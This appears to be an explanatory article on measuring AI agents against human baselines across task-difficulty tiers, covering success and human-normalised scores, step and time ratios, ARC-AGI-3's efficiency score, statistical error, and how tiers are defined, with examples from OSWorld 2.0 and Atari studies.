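# Comparing AI agents with human baselines across levels of task difficulty

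## Agents, task difficulty and human baselines

An AI agent is a system that acts over many steps in an environment, such as a computer desktop, to finish a task. Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. Benchmark developers often have people attempt the same tasks, then report the agent's score next to the human score or as a share of it. If they also sort the tasks by difficulty, they can check whether that share is lower on hard tasks than on easy ones.

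AI laboratories use these comparisons to describe progress. In *Introducing GPT-5.4*, OpenAI described the 75.0% success rate of a model it has since superseded on a test of desktop computer use as "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". Laboratories also refer to human abilities in their safety policies. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, that Anthropic and OpenAI both count a system that could automate a junior AI researcher's work as high risk.

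Buyers have a more practical question, which is whether an agent could do the work as well as the staff who do it now. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance on benchmark testing, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Governments are buyers too. NIST's AI centre will help the US government's central purchasing agency evaluate AI systems in the ordinary work of federal staff, under an agreement announced in *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026).

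### How a benchmark runs and scores a task

Agent benchmarks are more complex than tests in which a language model answers a question and receives a mark. In the usual sequence, as described by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, evaluators set a task in a particular environment and supply tools, the agent takes several rounds of actions, and an automatic check decides whether the result is correct.

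Suppose an agent is asked to change the delivery address on order 1042 in a web shop's office software. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot, and returns an action, such as a click at a certain point on the screen. The evaluators' software carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished or runs out of permitted steps. A grader, the piece of code that marks the attempt, then checks order 1042 in the shop's database instead of relying on the agent's closing message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked, where success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

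The same guide points out that a model cannot click on anything by itself. It needs software, called a harness, to send it screenshots and pass on its actions. Any score therefore measures the model and the harness together, even when it is reported under the model's name alone.

Graders can score a task mainly by binary completion, which gives credit only if the whole task is correct, or by partial scoring, which gives credit for the parts done correctly. Suppose an agent handling a refund request finds the problem and verifies the customer but fails to send the money. It would get no credit under binary completion and perhaps two thirds of the marks under partial scoring. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components because such an agent is better than one that fails immediately.

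The success rate is the share of tasks, or of attempts, that end in a correct result. The difference can matter because an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore often run several attempts, or trials, at each task. Suppose an agent succeeds in 75% of its attempts at some task. Given three independent attempts, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once and about a 42% chance of succeeding every time. All three figures are accurate, but only the 75% is comparable to the score of people who had a single try.

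A pass is also meaningful only if the task and the grader are sound. Zhu and colleagues call these conditions task validity and outcome validity. A task is valid if an agent can solve it if, and only if, the agent has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that a positive mark indicates success. In their example of a task validity failure, a customer wants to change a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse, so a program that returns nothing can get full marks without any information about ticket rules. Outcome validity fails when, for example, tests miss an error in computer code or a grader rejects a correct answer for its wording. Faults like these can also distort human scores, and there is no reason to expect them to distort human and agent scores by the same amount.

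### Difficulty tiers and human baselines

A difficulty tier is a group of tasks that a benchmark's designers rate as equally hard. They might base this rating on the number of steps, the number of programs involved or their own sense of how much judgement the work needs. The label "complex" therefore reflects the designers' decision, which later results may or may not support.

The range of task difficulty has to suit the benchmark's purpose. NAAIMES's guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that benchmarks that are too easy or too hard are no use for comparing models. If every agent scores 99%, or every agent scores zero, the scores don't show which agents are better. NAAIMES is an international network for AI measurement that includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union.

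Even when a benchmark's tasks are well spread in difficulty, a score such as 10% is hard to interpret without a comparison. NAAIMES recommends human baselines for this purpose. Evaluators often compare agents with other agents instead, but that standard shifts whenever someone releases a better model, while human performance stays stable for longer. McCaslin and colleagues worry that if evaluators only ever ask whether a new system is much better than the last one, they can lose sight of how capable the systems have become in absolute terms.

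A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the benchmark's tasks under stated conditions. It covers only the people who took part, with the time, tools and pay they had, so "human performance" is too broad a name for it. McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited, along with the time limit, the resources allowed and any incentives for doing well. They add that "expert" can mean different things, and that a person can hold a doctorate in a field without knowing much about the task.

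Reviews of published human baselines have found that they often have too few participants, which makes their estimates imprecise. For example, if people succeed on 60% of 50 independent attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%.

### An invented example with two tiers

Suppose a firm wants to know whether an agent could take over the work in its expenses software. It writes 100 simple tasks, such as entering a taxi receipt, and 100 complex ones, such as correcting and resubmitting a rejected claim for a trip in three currencies. It recruits 20 office workers who have never opened the program and asks each to attempt every task once. They succeed in 90% of attempts at the simple tasks and 60% of attempts at the complex ones. The agent succeeds on 72% of the simple tasks.

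The firm can now divide the agent's score by the human baseline to get the human-relative ratio, which on the simple tier is 72/90, or 0.80. What the ratio does on the complex tier depends on how far the agent falls. Here are two possibilities:

| | Simple tier | Complex tier | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 90% | 60% | one third |
| Agent, proportional decline | 72% | 48% | one third |
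| Ratio to office workers | 0.80 | 0.80 | |
| Agent, disproportionate decline | 72% | 24% | two thirds |
| Ratio to office workers | 0.80 | 0.40 | |

In a proportional decline, the agent and the people lose the same share of their scores, so the ratio between the scores stays the same. Both do worse on the complex tasks, and the gap between them here narrows from 18 percentage points to 12. In a disproportionate decline, the agent loses a larger share of its score than people do, and the ratio drops, here by half. This might suggest that complex work exposes some weakness in the agent that people do not share.

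The result depends partly on which people take the test. Suppose the firm repeats it with five accountants who have used the program every day for years, and they score 98% on the simple tier and 95% on the complex one. The agent from the proportional case scored 72% and 48%, so its ratio to the accountants falls from 0.73 on the simple tier to 0.51 on the complex one. The agent's scores haven't changed, but its decline is now disproportionate because the baseline comes from different people.

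### Reference point, ceiling and measure of difficulty

Readers of benchmarks put a human score such as the office workers' 60% to three different uses, often without separating them.

The most modest use of a human baseline is as a reference point for how the agent compares with a particular group of people. Almost any baseline works for this if its makers describe the people and conditions honestly and the comparison fits the decision at hand. The office workers are the right comparison if the firm would otherwise bring in temporary staff who have never seen the program, but not if it is thinking of replacing the accountants, because a ratio of 0.80 would then greatly overstate how well the agent compares with the people it would replace.

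Treating the same 60% as a ceiling is a much stronger step. A ceiling, in the strict sense, is a level that performance cannot exceed, and the accountants scored 95% on the same tasks. Even without the accountants' scores, there would be reason to doubt that 60% was the limit. If 12 of the 20 office workers solved each task, the average would be 60%, but every task would be solvable and the true limit would be 100%. The average would also be 60% if all 20 solved the same 60 tasks and nobody solved the other 40. Those 40 might be impossible, broken, or merely hard to do on a first encounter with the program, and the average does not show which.

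The tasks themselves provide better evidence about a strict ceiling than human pass rates do. Anthropic advises benchmark makers to write a reference solution for each task, a known correct result that passes the graders, because it proves that the task can be done. The guide calls a benchmark saturated when an agent passes all the solvable tasks, a limit that does not depend on how many people passed.

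People also use "ceiling" more loosely, to mean a level they do not expect an agent to exceed. A human score can support that expectation only if there is also reason to think that whatever held the people back will hold the agent back. The office workers might have been held back by an unfamiliar menu, boredom, or a slip in copying a figure, and an agent may share only some of these problems.

The third use is as a measure of difficulty. The office workers' fall from 90% to 60% is decent evidence that the complex tier is harder for people new to the program. It is weaker evidence about difficulty for anyone else, because part of the fall may come from having to find their way around the program, which the accountants already know. The accountants' scores are even less helpful here. They fell from 98% to 95%, a difference that five people could easily produce by chance, and a reader who had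 only those figures might conclude that the two tiers were about equally hard. The accountants' working time might still separate the tiers, if a taxi receipt takes them one minute and a rejected claim takes twenty. The office workers' scores are therefore the better measure of difficulty, although the accountants' scores give a much better idea of what a skilled user can achieve.

When a single argument uses one number for several of these purposes, an error in that number tends to affect all of them. McCaslin and colleagues warn that people who lack time, tools or motivation can produce an artificially low baseline. The office workers, for example, might have grown tired and rushed the complex tasks, scoring 60% when they would have scored 75% with a break and a bonus. The low figure would then make the complex tier look harder than it is and set the supposed ceiling too low. It would also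 hide a disproportionate decline in the agent's performance. The firm saw no change because the agent's 48% gives a ratio of 0.80 against the 60% baseline, the same as on the simple tier, but against 75% the ratio falls to 0.64.

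## How human-relative scores are calculated

Dividing the agent's score by the human score, 72/90 in the expenses example, makes sense for success rates because they have a natural zero. An agent that can do nothing scores 0%, and one with half the human score has solved half as many tasks.

For many scores, dividing the agent's result by the human's gives a misleading ratio. On a multiple-choice test with four options, pure guessing earns about 25%. An agent that scores 30% against a human's 90% has a ratio of 0.33, although it has done little better than guessing. The ratio is even more misleading when scores can be negative. In Double Dunk, a basketball game for the Atari 2600 console, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) lists an average of −15.5 for a human tester and −18.07 for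 an agent. Dividing the agent's score by the tester's gives 1.17, which would normally mean that the agent did better, but it lost by a wider margin than the tester did.

### The human-normalised score

Atari researchers avoid this problem by measuring both players from the score of random play. The method goes back to a 2015 paper in *Nature* by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues. They presented DQN (deep Q-network), a program that learned 49 Atari games by trial and error from the pixels on the screen and the game score. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives their formula:

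human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "random" is the average score of a player that picks its moves at random. Random play gets 0%, the professional games tester who supplied the human scores gets 100%, and an agent that does worse than random gets a negative score. The multiple-choice agent above would get (30 − 25)/(90 − 25), or about 8%, which describes its performance more fairly than 0.33.

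The table applies both formulas to five games, with the scores that van Hasselt and colleagues reprint from Mnih and colleagues.

| Game | Random | Human tester | DQN | Plain ratio | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Double Dunk | −18.6 | −15.5 | −18.07 | 1.17 | 17% |
| Beam Rider | 364 | 5,775 | 6,846 | 1.19 | 120% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 16.7 | 1,708% |
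| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2.47 | 2,539% |

DQN's Video Pinball percentage is so high because the tester beat random play by only 1,041 points. DQN beat it by 26,427, which is 25 times as much, although its raw score was only about two and a half times the tester's. Such a result reflects the tester's weak performance as much as the agent's skill. Rounding alone can also change a score when the denominator is small. Daley and Amato (2021), in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*, round DQN's Double Dunk score to −18.1 and get 16.1%, where van Hasselt and colleagues get 17.1%.

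When random play outscores the human, the formula's denominator is negative, so an agent that beats both gets a negative score. Random play outscored the human in Video Pinball when van Hasselt and colleagues ran a version of the test in which play begins from positions a human expert had reached. Random play averaged 20,452 and the human 15,641, so an agent that scored 30,000 would get −198%.

These extreme values explain why the mean and the median across games can differ widely. DQN's mean over the 49 games was 241% and its median 93.5%. Three games, Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout, account for almost half of the summed scores, and without them the mean drops to about 136%. The median ignores the size of extreme values, which makes it the safer summary of performance on a typical game. But it also ignores how badly an agent fails. DQN could have scored zero on all 24 games below the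 median, as it did on Montezuma's Revenge, and the median would still have been 93.5%. Assessing whether an agent copes with the hardest games therefore requires looking at its scores on those games.

Both summaries also depend on whose score counts as 100%. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call the usual reference a beginner's, although Mnih and colleagues had described their tester as a professional. Under the same formula, they found that human world records had a median of about 4,400%. When they set the records as 100% instead, the median for Rainbow, a successor to DQN, fell from about 200% to 4.2%, and Rainbow beat the record in only two games. A median of 200% on the old scale is clearly not *superhuman* if the word means better than the best people. The comparison with the records is also uneven, because record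 holders played for several hours and Rainbow's games stopped at 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend lifting the time limit for that reason.

### Ratios of steps and time

Success rates and game points don't measure how much effort a result took. An agent may take forty clicks to finish a task that a person can do in ten. Researchers can compare effort by dividing the agent's number of steps by a human's, and a lower ratio is better.

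*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) compares agents' step counts with a human reference on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Two graduate students in computer science wrote down the shortest sequence of actions they could see for each task, checked each other's work, and carried out the sequences to confirm that they passed. The leading agents of the time took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as these sequences. The comparison is strict because ordinary users, whom the study did not time, also open the wrong menu and go back. An agent with a ratio of 2 might well take no more steps than an ordinary user.

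The ratio also depends on what counts as a step. Clicking on a text box, typing a name and pressing the enter key are three actions, but an agent could plan all three from a single screenshot. Abhyankar and colleagues therefore counted both single actions and groups of actions that can be planned from one screenshot. Tasks in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc need an average of 13.6 actions, or 5.9 groups. An agent that took 14 steps on an average task would almost match the first count but take more than twice as many steps as the second.

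Time ratios can be far larger than step ratios. In one example, an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which Abhyankar and colleagues estimate should take a typical user under 30 seconds, giving a time ratio of at least 24. An agent spends most of its time calling the language model to plan and to check the last action, and these calls get slower as the record of earlier steps grows. Late steps in a long task can take three times as long as early ones, so doubling the number of steps usually more than doubles the time.

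Evaluators commonly leave failed runs out of the average ratio of agent steps to human steps, since an unfinished task has no meaningful number of steps to completion. This can make a better agent look worse. Suppose agent A solves 10 easy tasks out of 100, each in the same number of steps as a human, so its average ratio is 1.0. Agent B does equally well on those 10 and also solves 40 harder tasks, each in three times the human number of steps. B solves five times as many tasks as A, but its average ratio is 2.6.

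The same selection can hide a decline between difficulty tiers. An agent might solve 80% of simple tasks and 10% of complex ones, with a step ratio of 1.5 on both, because the complex tasks it solves are those with a short, obvious path. The ratio is accurate for the runs it covers, but it excludes 90% of the complex tasks.

A buyer also pays for failed runs. Suppose a person needs 10 steps for a task. The agent succeeds one time in four, using 20 steps, and when it fails it uses all 50 steps it is allowed. The step ratio for successful runs is 2. But the agent fails three times on average for every success, so each success takes 20 + 3 × 50 = 170 steps, or 17 times the human number. Even this assumes that someone notices each failure and restarts the task.

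Abhyankar and colleagues handle failures with two separate scores. The first, the efficiency-weighted success score, is an average over all tasks, in which a successful task earns the reference number of steps divided by the agent's number and a failed task earns zero. The second penalises each failure by the share of the step limit used, so the penalty is 0.2 for failing after 10 of 50 steps and 1 for failing after all 50. Weighting by efficiency can reverse a ranking. UI-TARS-1.5 solved slightly more tasks than Agent S2 running on Google's Gemini 2.5 (42.5% against 41.4%), but Agent S2 had the higher efficiency-weighted score (28.2% against 23.7%).

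### ARC-AGI-3's action efficiency score

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 135 puzzle games and a score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), that combines completion with efficiency. Players get no instructions and have to discover each game's rules and goal by acting. Each game has a series of levels that become harder. RHAE counts only actions that affect the game, so an agent loses no points for reasoning between moves, however long it takes.

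Let *h* be the human number of actions for a level and *a* the agent's. The human number comes from first-time players, and since April 2026 it has been that of the median player instead of the second best, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The natural measure of efficiency is *h*/*a*, which is 1 when the agent matches the human number and 0.5 when it needs twice as many actions. ARC Prize thought that half marks were too generous for such a wasteful solution, and squared the fraction:

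level score = (*h* / *a*)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, an agent that completes it in 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 scores (10/100)² = 1%. An uncompleted level scores zero. ARC Prize stops runs on its official leaderboard once an agent has used five times the human baseline on a level, so the lowest score there for a completed level is (1/5)², or 4%.

Each level's score is then capped so that one level can't dominate the overall result. Without a cap, if people need 20 actions and an agent finds a trick that takes 2, the squared ratio is 100. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the maximum for a level at 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the limit used to be 100%, but a player who was far ahead on every level except one could then still finish below 100% overall. The equation in the original paper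 applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.15², or 132%. The paper's text and the later documentation both give 115% as the maximum, so the equation is probably a mistake.

Later levels count for more. Level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on, because the first level is a tutorial that an agent may pass by luck. In a game with five levels the weights add up to 15, and the last level is worth a third of the score. Here is an invented game in which the agent gets stuck on level 5:

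| Level | Human actions | Agent actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 115% (capped from 123%) | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 50 | 36% | 4 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 5.34, and dividing by 15 gives a game score of 35.6%. The agent completed 80% of the levels. Using *h*/*a* without squaring, capping or weights would have given a score of 64%.

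A last rule caps the game score at the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that finished the first four levels at 115% each gets 10/15, or 66.7%, instead of 11.5/15, or 77%. The benchmark score is the plain average over all games.

RHAE depends on so many scoring choices that quite different agents can get similar scores. An agent that completes all ten levels of a game with twice the human number of actions gets 25%. One that matches people on the first five levels and then gets stuck gets 15/55, or 27%. The first agent can finish the game, though inefficiently, while the second may lack an ability it needs to continue. Without ARC Prize's level scores, RHAE is also a poor guide to how far agents fall behind people as difficulty increases, because the total already gives harder levels more weight.

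The forum writer momom2 also objects, in *momom2's shortform*, that the human baseline may be close to the best possible in one game and far from it in another. Suppose two levels can each be solved in 10 actions, and the reference player took 10 on the first and 30 on the second. An agent that takes 20 actions on each level scores 25% on the first and the maximum of 115% on the second, even though it played both equally efficiently.

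### Averaging the ratios

On a benchmark with many tasks, an evaluator can divide the agent's score by the human score for each task and average the ratios, or average the scores first and then divide. The two methods can give different results. Suppose people succeed in 10% of attempts at one task and 90% at another, and an agent succeeds in 30% and 45%. Averaging the ratios gives 1.75, which places the agent above people, while dividing the average scores gives 0.75, which places it below them.

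- The ratios are 3.0 and 0.5, and their average is 1.75.
- The average scores are 37.5% for the agent and 50% for people, and their ratio is 0.75.

The agent is 75% better than people by the first method and 25% worse by the second, though both calculations are correct. The ratio of averages is a weighted average of the individual ratios, with the human scores as weights: (10 × 3.0 + 90 × 0.5)/100 = 0.75. Tasks that people find hard therefore have little influence on it. These tasks count as much as any other in the average of ratios, and they often dominate it, because a small human score in the denominator can produce a very large ratio. Evaluators who want to compare tiers should say which method they used within each tier.

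ARC Prize averages level scores instead of dividing total actions because some levels are much longer than others. In one game, level 6 takes people about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five, so a score based on totals would mostly reflect level 6. Averaging by level instead has a large effect on scores. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent used 57% as many actions as people did over the 183 levels of the public games. Squaring the ratio of the human total to the agent's would give about 308%, but the agent's RHAE was 99.2%. The caps removed most of the credit for its lead, and it still lost points for extra actions on a few levels.

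OSWorld-Human's range of 1.4 to 2.7 also depends on how the step ratios are averaged. Abhyankar and colleagues divide an agent's success rate by its efficiency-weighted score and interpret the result as the average number of extra steps. For the six agents that worked from screenshots alone, this gives 1.5 to 2.7, almost exactly the published range. The result is the harmonic mean of the step ratios on successful tasks, which gives less weight to very long runs than the ordinary mean does. If an agent solves one task in the necessary number of steps and another in nine times that number, the ordinary mean of its ratios is 5 and the harmonic mean is 1.8. The leading agents' ordinary means were probably higher than the published range suggests.

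### Errors in the human score

Any error in the human score distorts the ratio, and the effect can be large. On Beam Rider, DQN gets 120% when measured against the tester's 5,775 points, so it appears to have passed human level. A table in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives a human score of 16,926.5 for the same game, which lowers the same DQN result to 39%. The two sets of human scores are easy to mix up. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) credits its reference values to Mnih and colleagues but lists 12.1 for Boxing, the figure in the later table. Van Hasselt and colleagues' copy of the original scores has 4.3. Using 12.1 instead of 4.3 would alone cut DQN's Boxing score from 1,708% to about 598%.

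Chance does similar damage on a smaller scale. An agent at 48% has a ratio of 0.80 to a human baseline of 60%. But if that baseline rests on 50 independent attempts, the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, and the ratio anywhere from 0.65 to 1.04. The agent's own score is uncertain too. For independent errors that are not too large, the relative errors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

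(relative error of ratio)² ≈ (relative error of agent score)² + (relative error of human score)²

If the agent's 48% comes from 100 tasks with one attempt each, its standard error is about 10% of its value, compared with 12% for the human score. The ratio of the two scores then has a standard error of about 16% of its value, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.56 to 1.04.

The other formulas magnify errors in the human score. Because RHAE squares the ratio, a human action count that is 10% too high raises an uncapped level score by 21%. In the human-normalised score, the effect of an error depends on its size relative to the gap between human and random play. If the Video Pinball tester had scored 3% more, DQN's result would have been 1,694% instead of 2,539%.

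Chance errors in the human baseline affect human-relative scores most on hard tasks, because the relative error of a success rate grows as the rate falls. With 50 independent attempts, the standard error is about 5% of the human score when people succeed 90% of the time, 12% when they succeed 60% of the time, and 28% when they succeed 20% of the time. An evaluator who gives each tier the same number of human attempts will therefore have the least reliable ratio on the hardest tier. Testing more agents doesn't help, because every agent's score is divided by the same human score. If that human score is 20% too low, every agent's ratio is 25% too high, and evaluators may mistake the agreement between agents for evidence that the ratios are right.

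## What makes a task hard, and for whom

In the expenses example, the firm decided which tasks were complex. Benchmark makers can also use their own judgement, or they can rate difficulty by the number of steps or programs a task involves, the time people need, how often people succeed, or how often agents succeed. The choice matters because an agent can fall further behind people as the tiers get harder under one method and keep level with them under another.

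### Ways of drawing tiers

Relying on the designer's judgement of difficulty takes the least effort of any method, but its record is mixed. *Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (2026) tested language models on ten types of question about computer networks, each labelled easy, medium or hard in advance. Capable models answered one of the three hard types correctly in 98 to 100% of cases and also did well on another. Only the third hard type, which asks for the smallest set of subnetworks, was difficult for every model. Llama 3.1 scored just 10% and 33% on two types labelled easy.

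Designers can label difficulty more reliably when they can adjust it directly. In *Anchor* (2026), a program generates business-software tasks and makes them harder by changing its parameters. The share of tasks that agents solved at least once in five attempts fell from 70.5% on easy tasks to 22.3% on hard ones for agents that worked through code, and from 56.0% to 9.5% for agents that operated the desktop. Both groups did worse on the tasks labeled hard, but the coding agents kept 32% of their easy-task score and the desktop agents only 17%. The size of a decline between two tiers can therefore depend on how the agent operates the software.

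Step counts are less objective than they look, because they depend on the route taken and one step can be much harder than another. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) used estimated steps as one guide when sorting website tasks into five levels. Their median estimate for the top level was 45 steps, yet fewer than 1% of agent runs hit the limit of 40 actions. Some agents stopped early because they wrongly believed they were done, but the estimates were still a poor forecast of how many actions agents would take. Counting the programs a task involves has a similar weakness, since a task in a single design program can be harder than copying a date between three programs.

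Human completion time puts very different tasks on one scale, which is why the evaluation organisation METR uses it to track agents' progress. But it doesn't separate hard work from tedious work. Entering 60 taxi receipts takes an hour and needs almost no judgement. Human success rates separate the two better, but measuring them requires many people per task. If three people try a task and two solve it, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

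Measuring agent success rates takes no extra work, because evaluators run the agents anyway. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide to writing command-line tasks, calls testing with agents the best available diagnostic of difficulty, but not its definition. Agents can easily do some work that would take a person days, yet stall on an interactive text menu that people find straightforward.

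### When the scores draw the tiers

Using an agent's scores to define the tiers causes a problem if someone then uses the tiers to explain those scores. Suppose the firm runs its agent once on each of 100 expenses tasks and labels the 50 it fails "hard". Suppose also that the tasks are equally difficult, with the agent having a 50% chance of success on each and office workers a 60% chance. The agent scores 100% on the easy tier and 0% on the hard one, while people score about 60% on both. The human-relative ratio drops from about 1.67 on the easy tier to zero on the hard one, and the firm might conclude that hard tasks expose a weakness peculiar to agents. But if it runs the agent again on the same tiers, the agent scores about 50% on each, and the ratio is about 0.83 on both.

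A second run removes the part of the decline that came from luck. Another part remains because the hard tier now holds the tasks that suit this agent least, which people may not find especially hard. The agent will tend to fall behind people on that tier simply because of how the firm chose the tasks. If the firm had sorted them by human failures instead, the agent would tend to catch up on the hard tier. These tiers can still describe where an agent fails, but it is circular to say that the agent fails there because the tasks are hard.

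Difficulty tiers based on one agent may not fit another. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, the scores of the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlated at only 0.42 across tasks. Their scores differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six.

The simplest remedy is to set the difficulty tiers before running any agent. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) recommends predicting each task's difficulty in advance, which makes unexpected results informative. A task that turns out much harder than predicted may be impossible or have a faulty grader, and one much easier than predicted may be familiar to the agent or have a shortcut.

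### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026), by XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators, introduced 108 long computer workflows, grouped them into tiers by how long they take a human, and compared the tiers with agents' results. In one workflow, the agent has to claim back the costs of a conference trip. It must read the reimbursement policy, find receipts in an inbox, check them against bank records, and look up an employee number in an old claim. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld.

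Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and binary completion requires passing all of them. The best agent in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of tasks. One recorded attempt at the conference claim ran for 493 steps and earned a partial score of 76% without completing the task. The choice of score can also change the agents' ranking. GPT-5.5 had a higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%).

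Completion falls with the length of the task:

| Estimated human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

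One task is worth four to six points in each row, so the small differences mean little. The overall decline is hard to attribute to chance, since GPT-5.5 completed 14 of the 70 tasks under 137 minutes and only one of the 38 longer ones. But the table doesn't include human success rates, and people might also finish fewer of the long workflows without an error, so the table alone can't show whether the decline is disproportionate.

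The human times are rougher than they look in the table. XLANG Lab describes the tasks as timed by two annotators, but according to the appendix, each annotator gave a range, such as "10–30 min" or "2–5 hours". The lab took the midpoint of each range and then the geometric mean of the two midpoints. If one annotator chose 10–30 minutes and the other 2–5 hours, the task's time would be √(20 × 210), or about 65 minutes. The annotators who wrote most of the tasks had learned the software from tutorials and documentation, so a professional who uses it daily might need much less time.

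To compare human and agent difficulty, XLANG Lab called a task easy for people if it took them under 30 minutes and hard if it took them over two hours. It called a task hard for agents if five models had an average partial score below 0.3.

| Difficulty for people | Tasks | Hard for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (under 30 minutes) | 9 | 44.4% |
| Medium (30 minutes to 2 hours) | 61 | 57.4% |
| Hard (over 2 hours) | 38 | 76.3% |

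The task counts are inferred from the percentages and agree with the length table, which also has 38 tasks above two hours. Difficulty for people and difficulty for agents are clearly related, but not closely. About 63% of all the tasks were hard for agents, and the share rises only to 76% among tasks that were hard for people.

Of the nine tasks that were easy for people, four (44.4%) were hard for agents. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 79%, so we can't conclude much from this percentage about easy tasks in general. The examples are more persuasive. In one booking task, a promotional pop-up keeps moving. A person follows the close button with the mouse, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where the button used to be.

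Whether a task counts as hard for agents also depends on which agents go into the average. Two of the five models, MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, had partial scores of about 22%. If the three stronger models score 0.45 on a task and these two score 0, the average is 0.27 and the task counts as hard. Without the weaker two, it would count as medium.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in the June tests, so the best agent's score of 20.6% is out of date. XLANG Lab warns that corrections to tasks and websites can change results, and that scores are comparable only within one release of the benchmark. Steel, which runs a public leaderboard, lists the makers' own runs together with those of vendors. Epoch AI, a research group, takes its figures from the benchmark's public leaderboard and reports binary completion with a limit of 500 steps. Snorkel AI, a partner in the project, reports on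 its *Computer Use* results page that leading agents score close to zero on the longest workflows, whatever the step limit.

### Do models fail where people expect them to?

Lexin Zhou and colleagues studied this question before today's agents, in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They gave several families of language models problems such as additions, anagrams and science questions, and compared the errors with how hard people expected each problem to be. The models did better on problems that people found easy, but no level of difficulty was low enough for people to rely on the answers.

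Later work supports that narrower finding and adds that the type of task can matter more than how demanding it is for people. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 language models on tasks that economists use to require effort from participants in experiments. The models averaged 100% on adding small numbers and 27.2% on counting the zeros in a table, although economists have traditionally considered addition the more demanding of the two. They also scored 25.0% on Sudoku, which many people find hard too. OSWorld 2.0 shows a similar pattern. Difficulty for agents broadly matches difficulty for people across its tiers, with exceptions where a task needs quick reactions or a visual check.

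### The same task in two versions

When difficulty tiers are made of different tasks, it is hard to tell why an agent does worse on one tier than another, however the tiers are labeled. A rejected claim in three currencies differs from a taxi receipt in length, screens, arithmetic and grader, and any of these could explain a worse result. A matched pair avoids this problem by running one task twice, once in a clean version and once with a single added obstacle. For example, the firm could repeat the taxi receipt task on a system where the first attempt to save silently fails.

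Yin and colleagues built 519 such pairs on seven imitation websites, including an email service, a shop and a patient portal. Both versions in a pair have the same instruction, starting data and test for success. The altered site may contain lookalike products, show an error that goes away after a retry, or falsely report that a change was saved. Under the study's rules, every obstacle must be detectable, and a competent user must be able to get round it.

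The difference in score between the two versions measures the effect of the obstacle. Task length, or a grader that wrongly rejects every answer, affects both versions equally and so does not contribute to the difference. The method also avoids defining difficulty tiers circularly, because the altered version is harder by design, not because an agent failed it.

People tried 140 of the 519 pairs. They attempted each version "cold", with only the instruction, and then "warm", repeating it immediately after a reset. The agents below attempted all 519 pairs and read the page as text, so the comparison with people is approximate.

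| | Clean | Altered | Points lost | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, cold | 76.4% | 66.4% | 10.0 | 13% |
| People, warm | 80.7% | 75.0% | 5.7 | 7% |
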